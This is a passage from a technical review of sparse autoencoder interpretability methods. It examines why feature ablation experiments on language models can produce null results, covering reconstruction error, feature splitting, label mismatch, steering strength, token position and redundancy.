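Some experiments don't add the error back. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, replaced the activation at each layer with the SAE decoder's output after editing the features. For its analysis of single features, *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* compares the edited reconstruction with the unedited one, so neither run contains $e$ and they differ only in the feature.

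That comparison is clean, but it can reverse the conclusion. In the constructed example, the unedited reconstruction has $c = 8$ and the edited one has $c = 2$. The probability falls from above 0.999 to 0.12, although ablating the same features seemed to make almost no difference before. The two units in the error had sustained the behaviour, and now both runs lack them. Two research groups could use the same model, dictionary and features and still disagree about whether the behaviour depends on those features. Only the version with the error added back shows what happens to the network as it normally runs.

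### What the reconstruction error carries

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, tested whether the error is only noise by treating the error at each site as a component of the network, alongside the features. They studied how two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, make a verb agree with its subject in sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars have". They kept a small set of components, fixed everything else at its average value, and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb survived. About 100 components explained most of the performance in Pythia, and about 500 did in Gemma. Also removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the models and limited how well any set of features could do. Removing the errors in the attention and MLP sublayers did less harm.

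So the residual-stream errors contained something the models needed. For a null result, it matters more whether the errors can sustain the behaviour when the features are gone. Marks and colleagues tested this too, and found that ablating only a few features eliminated the models' performance on the task even with every error left in place. The errors therefore didn't supply enough information about the subject's number for the models to choose the verb.

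The balance may be different for other variables. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the error of SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 on about 247,000 activations from ordinary text. They fitted a linear map to predict the error from the original activation. On new activations, the map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE, which it couldn't do if the error were random noise. They suggest that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large linear subspaces. If $v$ lies in one of these, direction ablation will remove the variable, but feature ablation will leave most of it.

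A wider dictionary may not solve the problem. The same study found that larger SAEs mostly have high error on the same tokens as smaller ones. In the middle layers, at a given sparsity, the part of the error that the linear map couldn't predict stayed about the same size regardless of the number of features. This part and the predictable part both increased the model's prediction loss in proportion to their size. However, these results are averages over general text, and they don't show how much of any particular variable is in the error.

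In the truth experiment, the normalised squared error of 0.21 means that the error is about 46% as long as the activation. The feature ablation that flipped 12.1% of answers removed 5.7% of the activation's length, so the error is about eight times as long as that edit. The error could easily contain a variable that affects the answers, although nothing in the experiment shows that it contains the one for truth.

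The size of the reconstruction error is also not a reliable guide to its effect on the model's behaviour. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compares transcoders with a simpler replacement that keeps only the layer's most active neurons and adds a trained linear correction. The simpler replacement reproduced the layer's output less accurately but kept the model's predictions closer to the original. Some of what a transcoder reproduces evidently makes little difference to behaviour, so a low reconstruction error doesn't establish that the features capture the part of the activation that does.

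### A variable spread over other features

A variable can also remain in features that the researcher didn't remove. One cause is feature splitting, in which an SAE learns several narrow features instead of a single broad one. A dictionary might have no feature for "France" in general but separate ones for French food, French politics and French place names. Larger dictionaries tend to contain more of these narrow features.

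*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* derives a formula for how far the removal of one feature differs from the removal of another at the edited layer. The same algebra can compare the removal of a feature with the removal of a direction:

$$\text{removal error} = 1 + r^2 - 2r\kappa\rho$$

Here $\kappa$ is the cosine between the feature's decoder direction and $v$. The cosine $\rho$ measures how well the feature's strength follows $v \cdot h$ from token to token, and $r$ is the overall size of the feature's strengths relative to those projections. A score of 0 means the two removals are identical, and removing nothing gives a score of 1.

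Suppose an SAE has split a concept over four features. Each points exactly along $v$ and fires at exactly the right strength, but only on its own quarter of the relevant tokens. Then $\kappa = 1$ and $\rho = r = 0.5$, which gives a removal error of 0.75. A search for the feature nearest to $v$ would find a perfect match, but ablating it would leave three quarters of the relevant tokens untouched. The paper's author checked the extreme case by shuffling the encoders among an SAE's features and leaving the decoder directions alone, so that each feature had a partner with an identical direction that fired on different tokens. None of these pairs had matching ablations.

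With ordinary retrained SAEs for vision models, ablating a feature's closest match in another SAE reproduced the original effect for 12% to 70% of pairs, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. A one-to-one match can't fully capture a feature that the other SAE has split into several.

Evidence from language models also suggests that a single feature often carries only part of a concept. Deng and colleagues made Gemma 2 2B answer questions about one country as if they were about another by switching off the features for the country in the prompt and amplifying those for the other country. This worked 96% of the time with whole groups of features and 83% of the time with only the most influential feature for each country.

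Feature absorption is a related problem that is harder to notice. An SAE might have a general feature for France and a specific one for Paris. Both should fire on the word "Paris", but training penalises the SAE for using more features than it needs. The SAE can avoid the extra penalty by adding the France direction to the Paris feature's decoder and leaving the France feature inactive on that word. The France feature then looks correct on almost every example a researcher is likely to inspect, but ablating it on "Paris" has no effect because its activation there is already zero.

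A feature can fail to fire on relevant inputs even without absorption. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many transcoder features closely track a single neuron of the layer they imitate. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, these features typically fired only about a third as often as their neurons. They probably missed the weaker activations, since a neuron's activation predicted very accurately whether its feature would fire. Ablating a feature leaves its neuron's contribution in place wherever the feature didn't fire.

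The last source of leftover is the SAE's training data. An SAE learns to reconstruct the activations in that data, so learning a feature for a concept that rarely occurs there does little to reduce its overall error. Engels and colleagues cite earlier work in which the frequency of concepts such as chemical elements and cities in the data predicted whether an SAE learned features for them. In an early example of the problem, Kissane and colleagues reported in 2024 that SAEs trained on general web text reconstructed a chat model's refusal direction poorly, whereas SAEs trained on chat data could reconstruct it from a few features. They compared reconstruction quality, so their result doesn't show how much refusal would remain after switching those features off.

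### The truth direction, removed both ways

Tiwari and colleagues applied both interventions to the same statements, so each result can be expressed as a share of the direction's effect, after subtracting the effect of random features from both. For the 16 features that ranked high both for alignment with the truth probe and for influence on the model's answer, the share is $(12.1 - 0.7)/(18.1 - 0.7)$, or about 66%.

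| Ablation | Answers flipped | Share of the direction's effect above random |
|---|---|---|
| Whole truth direction | 18.1% | 100% |
| 16 aligned and influential features | 12.1% | 66% |
| 16 most aligned features | 6.8% | 35% |
| 16 random features | 0.7% | 0% |

These are averages over five runs of 600 statements each. Ideally, one would subtract the effect of removing a random direction from the top row, since random features aren't quite the right baseline for it.

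In a separate set of runs, a trained procedure selected 16 features, taking account of how strongly each one fires. These features flipped 17.6% of answers, about 97% of the direction's effect. The dictionary therefore contained features that could change nearly as many answers as the direction, and the poor result for the most aligned features came largely from how the researchers had chosen them.

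The 16 aligned and influential features probably affect the model's answers mostly through components at right angles to the truth direction, so 66% should not be read as the share of the truth variable they carry. Removing the direction takes the probe's reading, $v \cdot h$, to zero, while removing those 16 features changed it by only about 5%. If the answers depended on this activation only through $v \cdot h$, it would be surprising for a 5% change to flip two thirds as many answers as a 100% change. The 16 most aligned features changed the reading by 16% but flipped half as many answers. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that their decomposition localises the direction's causal effect in the aligned and influential features, which seems too strong.

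Another result from the same paper supports this doubt. Ablating 54 aligned and influential features instead of 16 flipped 26.9% of answers, more than removing the entire direction did. By the calculation above, these features would "recover" about 150% of the effect. A ratio of effect sizes can't distinguish a faithful proxy from one that changes the answers through a different mechanism. Checking whether the two ablations flip the same statements would help.

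### A transcoder ablation that changed nothing

Deng and colleagues got a more extreme null result when they extended their method from SAEs to transcoders. They asked Gemma 2 2B to translate eleven English words into Spanish, French and German, which it could do perfectly. With SAE features, they succeeded 98% of the time in making it answer in a different language from the one the prompt requested. With transcoders, they found groups of features that affected the output for only seven of the eleven words, and they changed the language about 27% of the time. On some prompts, switching off essentially all of the most active features did not change the output.

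The model translated correctly throughout, so this result can't mean that it has no mechanism for translation. The researchers attribute the result at least partly to reconstruction error, but report no test of that explanation, and there are others. A transcoder imitates only the MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token position separately. Removing features from even an error-free transcoder would therefore leave in place whatever the attention heads had written to the residual stream. The many less active features also remained on, and later layers may have compensated for the loss.

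A researcher could separate these explanations by replacing the entire output of the MLPs with its average over other prompts. If the model could still translate, the target language must be available from somewhere other than the MLPs, and the transcoder's error would not be needed to explain the null result. If translation failed, the researcher would restore only the error terms. If translation then recovered, the error would have been enough for the model to translate without the rest of the MLP output.

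The contrast between 98% and 27% is also hard to interpret because the SAE experiments discarded the reconstruction error. If the transcoder experiments kept it, as the researchers' explanation implies, the two kinds of feature were tested under different conditions.

### Looking for a steering vector's features

Decomposing a vector into features can produce a null result without any ablation. If a steering vector (a direction added to the activations) works because it represents a concept, and an SAE has a feature for that concept, the SAE's decomposition of the vector should include that feature.

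Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, used this prediction to test the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent concepts as directions. The test covered 950 concepts, four methods of making steering vectors and five layers of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B. For every combination of method and layer, the expected feature was among a vector's top 20 for at most 0.4% of concepts, which was not significantly above chance. Vectors trained by gradient descent changed behaviour the most, but they were nearly at right angles to the features for their concepts.

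Having too few concepts can't explain this result. If the dictionary had 16,384 features, a common size for this model, and each concept had one correct feature, chance would put the correct feature in the top 20 for about one of the 950 concepts. Six such concepts would have been enough for statistical significance, even after correcting for all 20 combinations of method and layer. So the expected features were almost never in the top 20. What that implies depends on whether the decomposition could have found them.

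Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) had used the same model in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* and given two reasons to doubt that they can. They made a steering vector for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, by averaging the difference in activations within 340 pairs of prompts, one expressing corrigibility and the other not. They then ran this vector and, for comparison, a vector of zeros through an SAE's encoder. The two vectors shared four of their top five features, at similar strengths. The leading feature had a strength of 95 for the steering vector and 89 for the zeros.

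This happened because a steering vector is much shorter than the activations the SAE was trained on, so the encoder's constants overwhelm it. Lengthening the vector doesn't solve the problem. Ordinary activations share a large background component whatever the prompt, and the encoder's constants cancel it. Subtracting one activation from another to make a steering vector removes that background, so the constants have nothing to cancel.

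Their other reason is that SAE features can't have negative strengths. A steering vector is a difference, so it should turn some features down. Of the features that fired on either kind of prompt, 51.2% fired more strongly on the prompts without corrigibility. The SAE gives features like these a strength of zero, however much the vector suppresses them. It can also assign a positive strength to the wrong feature instead. In one case, the vector pointed away from a feature that was active on the prompts without corrigibility. The SAE assigned a positive strength to an unrelated feature whose direction was nearly opposite to the first, although the unrelated feature rarely fired on either kind of prompt.

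How far Mayne and colleagues' objections apply to Shukla's result depends on how the features were ranked. If the vectors went through the encoder, both objections apply, and the encoder's constants would push the same few generic features to the top for every concept. Shukla reports that, for some methods, the apparent matches were mostly features for formatting and syntax. Running a vector of zeros through the same procedure would show whether these matches came from the constants. If the features were instead ranked by the angle between the vector and each decoder direction, the constants have no effect. Shukla's finding that the gradient-trained vectors were nearly at right angles to the concept features seems to come from this kind of comparison, in which case the objections would not account for it.

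But even that finding is only weak evidence against linear representation. The hypothesis is that each concept has a direction, which allows vectors pointing elsewhere to produce the matching behaviour, and gradient descent can find any vector that does. The dictionary may also lack a good feature for the concept, for any of the reasons above. The evidence better supports the narrower conclusion in the paper's title, that a steering vector can change behaviour without representing the concept it is named after.

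Mayne and colleagues proposed addressing both of their objections by running each prompt's activations through the SAE separately and then subtracting the feature strengths. This way, the SAE receives only the kind of input it was trained on, and the differences can be negative. They left testing this to future work and noted that using two decompositions could increase the effect of SAE error.

### A task that nine features could disable

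*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* shows that feature ablation can give strong results, even though a variable can survive it in many ways. In one of its tasks, the model has to work out an invented rule from the prompt, because the meanings of the words don't help. For example, a prompt might establish that "smell" together with "produce" means "find", then give a jumbled list of words that includes both. The correct response is "find". The researchers picked the features that were active on at least 90% of examples, and found nine in an SAE with about 65,000 features.

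Removing these nine features cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, compared with an average of 93.6% in 20 runs that removed equally active control features. Accuracy started at 100% because the researchers used only examples that the model had answered correctly. They switched the features off at the last token of the prompt and added the reconstruction error back, so the model still had the error and all the other features, but these weren't enough to do the task.

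These features are active on nearly every example, whatever the particular rule, so they may belong to some general machinery for following patterns in a prompt. If so, the result shows that ablating features can have a large effect, but not that it isolated one narrow variable. Four of the paper's five tasks had such features, and removing a feature usually changed the model's output in a different way on each prompt. An experimenter who tracked the probability of one fixed word across prompts could have averaged these changes away and reported no effect.

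The size of the effect also depended on the SAE. The researchers repeated the test on the same task, model and layer with an SAE of the same size but an older design (a ReLU SAE, which penalizes active features instead of allowing a fixed number). Their selection rule found 25 features, and switching off all of them reduced accuracy only to 76.5%, against 93.4% for the controls. The model did the task the same way in both tests, so the 58-point difference must come from the SAEs and the features the rule selected.

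## Choosing the features, the place and the strength

A feature intervention can give a null result even when the dictionary represents the variable well, because the experimenter may change the wrong features, or change the right ones at the wrong tokens or by the wrong amount.

### Features that detect a concept and features that change the output

Researchers usually name a learned feature by what its encoder detects. They collect the passages that activate the feature most strongly and ask a language model to describe what the passages have in common. The resulting label describes the text that activates the feature, and is only a guess about how later layers use the decoder direction.

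In *SAEs Are Good for Steering If You Select the Right Features*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave each feature two scores. The input score measures how well the feature captures a pattern in the model's input, and the output score measures how predictably the feature changes the model's output. Few features scored highly on both. Steering worked two to three times better after they discarded features with low output scores. Picking features by their labels therefore tends to find ones that detect the concept but may have little influence on behaviour. Ablating those features can have no effect even if the model uses the concept through other features.

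Labels can also be wrong about what a feature detects. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (January 2026) tried to reproduce the main results of *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a 2024 study of SAE features by Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic. They used the open model Llama 3.1 8B and publicly available SAEs, and they reproduced the basic results. A layer 18 feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" fired on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and amplifying it made the model name coffee instead of a margarita as its favourite drink.

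Other features matched their labels less well. One in layer 29, labelled "references to coffee", fired on the letters "coff", including in "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it, the model completed a sentence about a funeral with words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". Another feature, which supposedly detected drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", fired after phrases like "cup of" and "drank", even when the drink was poison. It didn't fire on the word "coffee" by itself, so ablating it there would do nothing.

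Ronge and colleagues found more than 150 features with "coffee" in their labels across the model's 32 layers. For five of them, all in layer 18, they wrote a list of ten words or phrases to suit each label. The intended feature responded more strongly than the other four on only two of the five lists. They chose examples to show what can go wrong, so their results don't show how often labels fail. But a researcher who ablates one "coffee" feature and sees no effect has tested only one of many candidates, and the label was weak evidence that it was the right one.

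### How selection changed a benchmark result

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) compared ways of making Gemma 2 models write about a given concept while answering ordinary instructions. It tested 500 concepts at each of four layers in two models. A language model rated each response 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any one of them is low. Prompting the model to include the concept worked best, followed by fine-tuning. SAE features did worse than even a simple steering vector made from the difference in average activations with and without the concept.

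The benchmark took its concepts from the labels of the SAE features, so a feature with a bad label had little chance of scoring well. Wu and colleagues also tried using labelled examples to choose a better feature for each concept. But they chose the feature that best detected the concept, which still selects features by what activates them rather than by their effect on the model's output.

Jørgensen and Hansen reported in *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026) that SAEs from the same public collection could score close to LoRA, a widely used form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. They kept the benchmark's scoring method but changed how they found and labelled the features.

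| | Wu and colleagues | Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|
| Source of labels | Language-model descriptions of each feature | Tags that users gave their posts on Stack Exchange |
| Concepts tested | 500 sampled from the labels at each layer | Up to 50 of the best matches between a feature and a tag in each forum |
| Edit | Add a multiple of the decoder direction | Fix the feature at a chosen strength and keep the reconstruction error |
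| Choice of strength | Best on half of ten instructions, for each concept | Best of 20 values by cross-validation, for each match |

To match features to tags, Jørgensen and Hansen measured the share of each post's tokens on which a feature fired, then checked how well that share predicted the post's tags. In a good match, the feature had to fire on most posts with the tag and few without it. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with low output scores, then kept the best of the remaining pairs.

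The new edit probably explains little of the improvement. Fixing feature $i$ at strength $\alpha$ gives

$$h' = h + (\alpha - z_i)\,d_i$$

which is the same as adding $\alpha d_i$ on every token where the feature is inactive, and a sparse feature is inactive on most tokens. The choice of strength may not explain much either. Jørgensen and Hansen say that the original benchmark used one strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing it separately for each concept. Using SAEs with fewer active features per token made little difference, and the output-score filter gave only a modest improvement.

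Selection itself seems to have mattered. The features the new procedure found steered better than randomly chosen ones, even under their old labels and without the output-score filter. This complicates the distinction between input and output features, because matching tags tests what a feature responds to, yet it found features that were good at changing the output. Perhaps a feature that tracks a whole topic across long posts is more likely to influence what the model writes than one that tracks a word fragment or phrase.

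The rebuttal doesn't show that SAEs have caught up with fine-tuning in general. Prompting still scored higher. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from the original benchmark and didn't rerun LoRA with the new labels. Prompting improved with those labels, possibly because a tag like "baseball" is easier to follow than a long description, and LoRA might have improved too. They also kept only the best matches, which shows that the dictionaries contain some features that steer well, but not that they contain one for any given concept. A researcher retesting a mechanism can't swap its variable for one with a better feature. Both tests amplified features, so neither measured how often ablating a well-chosen feature would reveal a real mechanism.

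### A close match that never fires

A researcher can choose the feature whose decoder direction has the highest cosine similarity with the direction from the original intervention, instead of relying on labels. Tiwari and colleagues chose their 16 most aligned features in roughly this way. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) tested the approach on a toy network whose true features were known.

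The network compressed 32 input features into eight dimensions and learned to represent 22 of them well. Bal trained two SAEs on its activations, a good one that allowed four active dictionary entries at a time and a deliberately poor one that allowed 13. Bal paired each true feature with the nearest dictionary entry and counted the feature as recovered if their absolute cosine similarity was at least 0.90. Bal then presented each feature alone and ablated the matching entry.

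In the good SAE, all 22 features passed the cosine test, but two of their matches, with cosines of 0.9997 and 0.9998, never fired when the feature was present, so ablating them had exactly zero effect. In the poor SAE, three of 18 recovered features had the same problem. The paper's abstract reports a rate of 77%, but this comes from an earlier run and counts 17 of all 22 matched pairs, only one of which Bal identifies as having passed the 0.90 test.

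The near-perfect matches failed because the network had stored some pairs of features at opposite ends of the same line. The SAE learned one entry for each line, and that entry fired for only one of the two features because an entry's strength can't be negative. For example, one entry fired whenever feature 1 was present, and ablating it removed feature 1 with little damage to the others. Feature 8 pointed the opposite way, and the same entry was its closest match but stayed at zero when feature 8 was present. When Bal forced the entry to a negative value, feature 8's output rose 310 times as much as the other outputs moved on average. In all five such pairs across the two SAEs, ablating the entry did nothing to one of the features, even though the same entry could steer it.

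If true and false statements lie at opposite ends of a truth direction, an SAE may need separate features for the two ends. Ablating only the features that point towards "true" would then leave the other end in place. Direction ablation doesn't have this problem, because it sets $v \cdot h$ to zero whether the value was positive or negative.

The sign matters for steering as well. Bal's first steering code always pushed in the positive direction, whether a match pointed towards the true feature or away from it. In one check, the match pointed away, so the push should have lowered an output that was already at zero. But the network's last step replaces negative outputs with zero, so the measured effect was exactly 0.0. With the sign corrected, the effect was positive. A language model doesn't clip its outputs like this, but a bounded measure can hide an effect in a similar way. If a model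 already refuses none of the prompts, an intervention that makes refusal even less likely will leave the refusal rate at 0%.

Bal also applied the procedure to a published SAE for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts and a looser cosine threshold of 0.5. Only seven concepts had a match above the threshold, and one of those matches never fired, which left too few to estimate a rate. A single entry was the nearest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, which is a more worrying result for this way of choosing features.

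### Going below zero

Steering can go further than ablation by giving a feature a negative strength, which it never has during normal operation. In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to make Gemma models lose hazardous knowledge of biology. Setting biology features to zero was ineffective, but setting them to negative values made the models fail some questions they had previously answered correctly. If the researchers had tried only zero, they would have reported a null result for features that could change the behaviour.

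Negative values can work where zero doesn't because of what ablation leaves behind. Holding feature $i$ at $-k$ gives

$$h' = h - z_i d_i - k d_i$$

The first subtraction is ordinary ablation, and the second adds a push in the opposite direction. In the constructed example from the previous section, ablating the chosen features removed 6 of the 10 units along $v$ and left 4, which was enough to sustain the behaviour. An extra push of 4 would bring the value to zero, as direction ablation does.

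But the push has a fixed size, while the remainder varies between prompts. If only 1 is left on another prompt, the same push lowers the value to −3, a state the model may never normally enter.

Negative steering also adds the feature's own error to the activation. Suppose for simplicity that a single feature carries the 6, and that its decoder direction has a cosine of 0.8 with $v$. Moving the activation 4 units along $v$ with this feature also moves it 3 units at right angles to $v$. Ablation has a similar side effect, of 4.5 units in this example, but those units cancel something that the SAE attributed to the feature on this prompt. The further 3 units from negative steering instead add the reverse of whatever else the decoder direction represents. For example, if a "biology" feature partly represents exam questions, a strong negative push could make the model worse at exams in general,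 including biology exams.

An effect that appears only below zero is thus evidence that the direction can influence the behaviour, but weak evidence that the behaviour depended on the feature. Ablation and steering below zero are easy to confuse because papers use different scales for strength. Ronge and colleagues multiply the feature's existing strength by a steering coefficient and add the result to that strength. A coefficient of 0 therefore changes nothing, −1 ablates the feature and −2 reverses its sign. They suppressed the "coffin" feature with a coefficient of −20, so the result doesn't show whether ablation would have removed the word.

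### Labels that hold at only some strengths

Researchers often check a feature's label by steering it at one strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, varied the strength and found that the same feature could appear to do different things. They studied a feature in Qwen3-1.7B that fired most strongly when the model disclaimed human qualities, with phrases like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They asked the model about its identity and counted the responses that contained such a disclaimer.

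| Push along the feature | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

If the label described the feature's effect, amplifying the feature should have produced more disclaimers, or at least no fewer. Instead, a push of +500 made the model talk like a contemplative philosopher. Someone who tried only that strength might conclude that the feature suppresses disclaimers. At −500, the disclaimer rate fell by about 15 percentage points, a change that could easily go undetected in a small study.

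Part of the change at +500 was damage to the responses. Only 12 of the 96 passed a check for repetition and variety of vocabulary, compared with 89 without steering. Pushing a similar feature in Gemma 2 2B by −200 left 88.9% of responses intact and lowered the share with disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1%. But the model also spoke as a collective "we" in every response, up from 5.6%. An experiment that counted only disclaimers would have found a moderate effect and missed the shift to "we".

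Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen don't know how common such features are. They screened 50 features in Qwen and found no further coherent switch, but they attribute this to Qwen's text deteriorating at the strengths needed to change its style.

Raising the strength until something happens can produce an effect for almost any feature. The usual automated checks for broken text look for repeated words and very short responses. In some of these experiments, they flagged no responses even though vocabulary variety had fallen to about a third of normal. More strength may raise the sensitivity $s$, but it also raises the false-positive rate $a$. Staying within a range that leaves the model's abilities intact doesn't solve this because, as Ronge and colleagues note, a feature could pass a test of preserved abilities because steering it does nothing.

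Changing several features together raises the same problem, since it also increases the total strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three Qwen features, including the disclaimer feature. At −500, suppressing one alone left the model's recipes and repair instructions intact, but suppressing all three filled 7 of 72 responses with meaningless codes. Random pushes of about the same total size did this in 6 of 2,400 responses, and five other sets of three features did it in none of 360, so the particular features evidently mattered.

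However, the three pushes combined were 1.9 times as long as one. When the researchers doubled the push on a single feature, 1 of 90 responses contained the codes, which isn't clearly different from 7 of 72. On Llama 3.1 8B, suppressing one feature with a push of matching size did about as much damage as suppressing three. So when one feature gives a null result and a group gives an effect, the group may contain more of the mechanism, or the combined push may just have been stronger.

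### Which token to measure

A feature can fire on hundreds of tokens in a dataset, but many experiments measure its effect at only one, usually the token where it fires most strongly. That token depends on the SAE, and *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, August 2026) showed that this can make two dictionaries look more different than they are.

For each of two small Gemma models, Noël trained six SAEs from the same initial weights, so that each numbered feature began as the same direction in all six. The SAEs differed in one training choice each, such as the learning rate or the order of the text. For Gemma 2 2B, a feature's strongest activation fell on the same token in two SAEs only 13.9% of the time, compared with 3.5% by chance. SAEs that Google had released for this model agreed more often, but on only 30% to 48% of matched features.

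The choice of tokens matters because about two thirds of the variance in the measured effect came from differences between tokens for the same feature and SAE. When each SAE used its own preferred tokens, 7.6% of the variance in Gemma 2 2B appeared to come from differences between SAEs that were specific to particular features. When all six SAEs used the same tokens, this share was indistinguishable from zero. In Gemma 3 1B, it fell from 11.9% to 2.4%, or to 6.3% under a different rule for choosing the shared tokens.

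Agreement on the strongest token in Gemma 2 2B fell from 18.1% to 10.0% as the evaluation text grew sixteenfold, because there were more candidate tokens. Still, the share of variance that Noël could remove was modest to begin with, at least for the features that fired on shared tokens in all six SAEs. The larger risk for a single retest is that the feature happens to have little effect at the one token tested.

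A retest can also differ from the original experiment in how many tokens it changes. Direction ablation often acts on every token, while feature ablation may act only on the last token or the one with the strongest activation. If later layers have already copied the variable from an earlier token, the feature ablation comes too late. The layer matters for similar reasons. Ronge and colleagues found that steering in early layers tended to make the output chaotic, while steering in late layers tended to have little effect. They based this on examples, not a systematic comparison.

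Published papers often don't give enough detail to check these choices. Noël reviewed five papers that ablate single features and report the size of the effect, and concluded that none of them reports the token position. However, Noël's table lists Templeton and colleagues as measuring at one selected token. In the sections reviewed from the other four papers, Noël found no statement of the position. Some of the researchers may have controlled for position without reporting it.

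The size of the edit can matter as much as its position. Ablating a feature that fires strongly changes the activation more, and in Noël's data the typical edit was about four times as large for the most frequently active tenth of features as for the rarest tenth. In one comparison, ablating the rarest features of a trained SAE had about 0.7 times the effect of ablating similarly rare features from a dictionary of random directions, but about 1.7 times the effect per unit of change to the activation. Both differences were statistically significant, so the same ablations could support opposite conclusions about whether training had found features that matter.

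## How redundancy and self-repair hide a real mechanism

An ablation can remove the right variable completely, at every token, and leave the behaviour unchanged because another part of the network does the same job. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces this problem to the account of causation behind most interpretability experiments. In this account, which the philosopher David Lewis made precise in 1973, an effect depends on a cause if it would occur with the cause and would not occur without it. Ablation tests the second condition.

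Mueller uses an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at the same bottle. If both rocks hit at the same moment and each is enough to break the bottle, it would still have broken if only one had been thrown. Neither rock passes Lewis's test, although the rocks plainly broke the bottle. Philosophers call this overdetermination. If Suzy's rock arrives first, Billy's does nothing, but it would have broken the bottle if Suzy had not thrown. This is preemption, where a backup acts only when the first cause fails. Neural networks can also show self-repair, in which later layers change their response and make up for what the ablation removed.

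### Two carriers and one threshold

Suppose two components of a network each add 4 to a variable when active, and the model answers "yes" if the total is above 3 and "no" otherwise. On a prompt where both components are active, the total is 8. Removing either one leaves 4, so the model still answers "yes", and a researcher who ablates the components one at a time gets two null results. On another prompt, neither component is active, so the total is 0 and the model answers "no". Patching in either component's activation from the first prompt raises the total to 4 and changes the answer to "yes".

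So patching finds two causes where ablation finds none. The second component contributes 4 whether or not the first is there, so no repair process is involved. Removing both components from the first prompt does change the answer.

Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves a general version of this result for an idealised network whose decision depends on a sum of contributions. Let $\alpha_i(x)$ be the activation of component $i$ on input $x$, and $\beta_i$ its effect on the decision score per unit of activation. Patching the component from input $x_A$ into input $x_B$, or ablating it on $x_B$, changes the score by

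$$\text{patching: } \beta_i\,[\alpha_i(x_A) - \alpha_i(x_B)] \qquad \text{ablation: } -\beta_i\,\alpha_i(x_B)$$

The effect of patching a component depends on how much the component differs between the two inputs, while the effect of ablating it depends on its level on one of them. Either quantity can be large while the other is small, so a component can be sufficient to change the answer under patching without being necessary under ablation.

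The two-carrier example uses ablation on one prompt and patching on the other, but the two interventions can also disagree on a single prompt. In Khemais's construction, the score on the receiving prompt is 1 below the threshold, and every component has an activation of −½ there and 1 on the other prompt. Patching in one component adds 1½ to the score and changes the answer, but removing one adds only ½, which is too little to change it.

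Ablation and patching can also disagree in the opposite direction. If a single component contributes 4 on every prompt and nothing else contributes, ablating it changes the answer, but patching replaces one 4 with another and leaves the answer the same. Researchers who find a mechanism by ablation can therefore get a null result when they retest it by patching between prompts that don't differ in the relevant variable.

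Khemais's theorem is about edits to a network's weights, but he also proves that, for a single component, such an edit has the same effect as the corresponding edit to its activation. A more serious limitation is that the theorem assumes removing one component leaves the others unchanged. This is false for an attention head and the MLP in the same layer, because the MLP reads the head's output. Khemais measured this interaction for 39 ablations in small transformers trained on an artificial task. The idealised model's predictions of the edited network's behaviour tended to be worse when the interaction was larger (rank correlation −0.83).

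Whether overdetermination produces a null result also depends on where the threshold is. If the threshold applies only to the final choice of answer, measuring log-odds will reveal the effect. On the logistic curve in the constructed example two sections ago, removing one component lowers the log-odds of "yes" from 10 to 2, which is half the drop from removing both.

The threshold could instead be inside the network. Suppose a later neuron outputs 1 whenever the total is above 3, and the rest of the network reads only that neuron. If the total stays above 3 when one component is removed, nothing after the neuron changes, so no measure of the output can detect the removal. Mueller describes a softer version in which the later component is near its ceiling, so a second cause adds little to the first. He points out that researchers had not yet found strict overdetermination in a large language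 model when he wrote, and that multiple causes more often add up, so each has a measurable effect. If causes generally add up, many apparent cases of overdetermination should disappear when researchers measure log-odds instead of counting changed answers.

### Backups and layers that change their response

Better measures of the output don't help as much with preemption and self-repair. Here is a constructed example of each, again with a threshold of 3.

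| Case | Total before removing the first component | Total after |
|---|---|---|
| Overdetermination | 4 + 4 = 8 | 0 + 4 = 4 |
| Preemption by a backup | 4 + 0 = 4 | 0 + 4 = 4 |
| Self-repair by weaker suppression | 4 + 4 − 4 = 4 | 0 + 4 − 0 = 4 |

In the last row, a later layer subtracts 4 while the first component is active and stops when that component is ablated. The total changes only under overdetermination. In the other two cases even the log-odds stay the same, so a researcher has to compare what the later components contribute before and after the ablation.

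The categories overlap, since a backup that becomes active in a later layer is also a form of self-repair. Mueller classes the known examples of self-repair as preemption, and says that simple ablation would find the first cause in such cases but not its backup. That is true only if the backup makes up for only part of the loss. In the table, removing the first component doesn't change the output.

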